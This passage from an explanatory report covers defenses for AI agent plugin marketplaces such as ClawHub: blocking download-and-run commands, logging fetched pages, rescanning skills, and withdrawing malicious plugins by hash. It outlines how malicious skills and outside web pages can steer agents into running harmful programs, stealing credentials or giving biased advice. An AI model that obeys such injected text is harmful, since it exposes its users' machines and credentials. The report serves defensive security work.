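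A complete ban on outside instructions is harder to enforce, because any text that an agent reads may influence what it does, and a plugin that reads email or searches the web has to load text from strangers. The user's software can instead block the most dangerous actions that such text could prompt. For example, Moltis by default blocks suspicious commands when a skill installs its dependencies, including commands that download a program and run it immediately. A rule like this won't stop outside text from making an agent give biased advice.

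The software can also record the address, time and hash of everything a plugin loads. A record helps people find out afterwards whether their agent read the harmful version of a page, though it doesn't prevent the first theft. Such records could also have provided an independent check of AIR's claim to have reached 26,000 agents.

### Rescanning listed plugins and withdrawing installed ones

ClawHub rescans its skills every day, which helps when scanners are updated to recognise malware they missed before. But rescanning unchanged files can't detect changes to an outside page that a plugin loads. The marketplace has to run the plugin again and let it load the current page.

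At SkillDetonate's speed, running all of ClawHub's roughly 67,000 skills once a day would take about 120 machines. Testing only the 17.7% that fetch untrusted outside content would take about 21. Testing those skills weekly would take only three, but a page that turned malicious would stay undetected for three and a half days on average, even if the test always recognised it. An attacker's server could also send the tester the old, harmless page.

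Removing a plugin from a marketplace doesn't remove it from users' computers. Vercel and GitHub took down the malicious skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had installed the skills still had to delete them themselves. Many of them probably never heard about the report.

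A marketplace can publish a list of withdrawn plugins, identified by hash, which each user's software checks regularly. Visual Studio Code similarly uninstalls extensions automatically when Microsoft has confirmed they are malicious. It is safer to disable a plugin first and delete it later, because a mistaken withdrawal would otherwise delete a legitimate plugin for every user at once. Moltis has an emergency switch that disables all third-party skills, which is useful when a user suspects an attack but doesn't know which skill is responsible.

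Withdrawing a plugin by its hash misses altered copies, because changing a single character produces a new hash. Zenity warns that copies of the malicious instructions may remain in other repositories and catalogues, so the marketplace would again need to search for the harmful code or server address.

Withdrawing a plugin also can't undo a theft. Zenity advises users to treat both the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran. A withdrawal notice should therefore list the credentials the plugin could have read, so that users can replace them.
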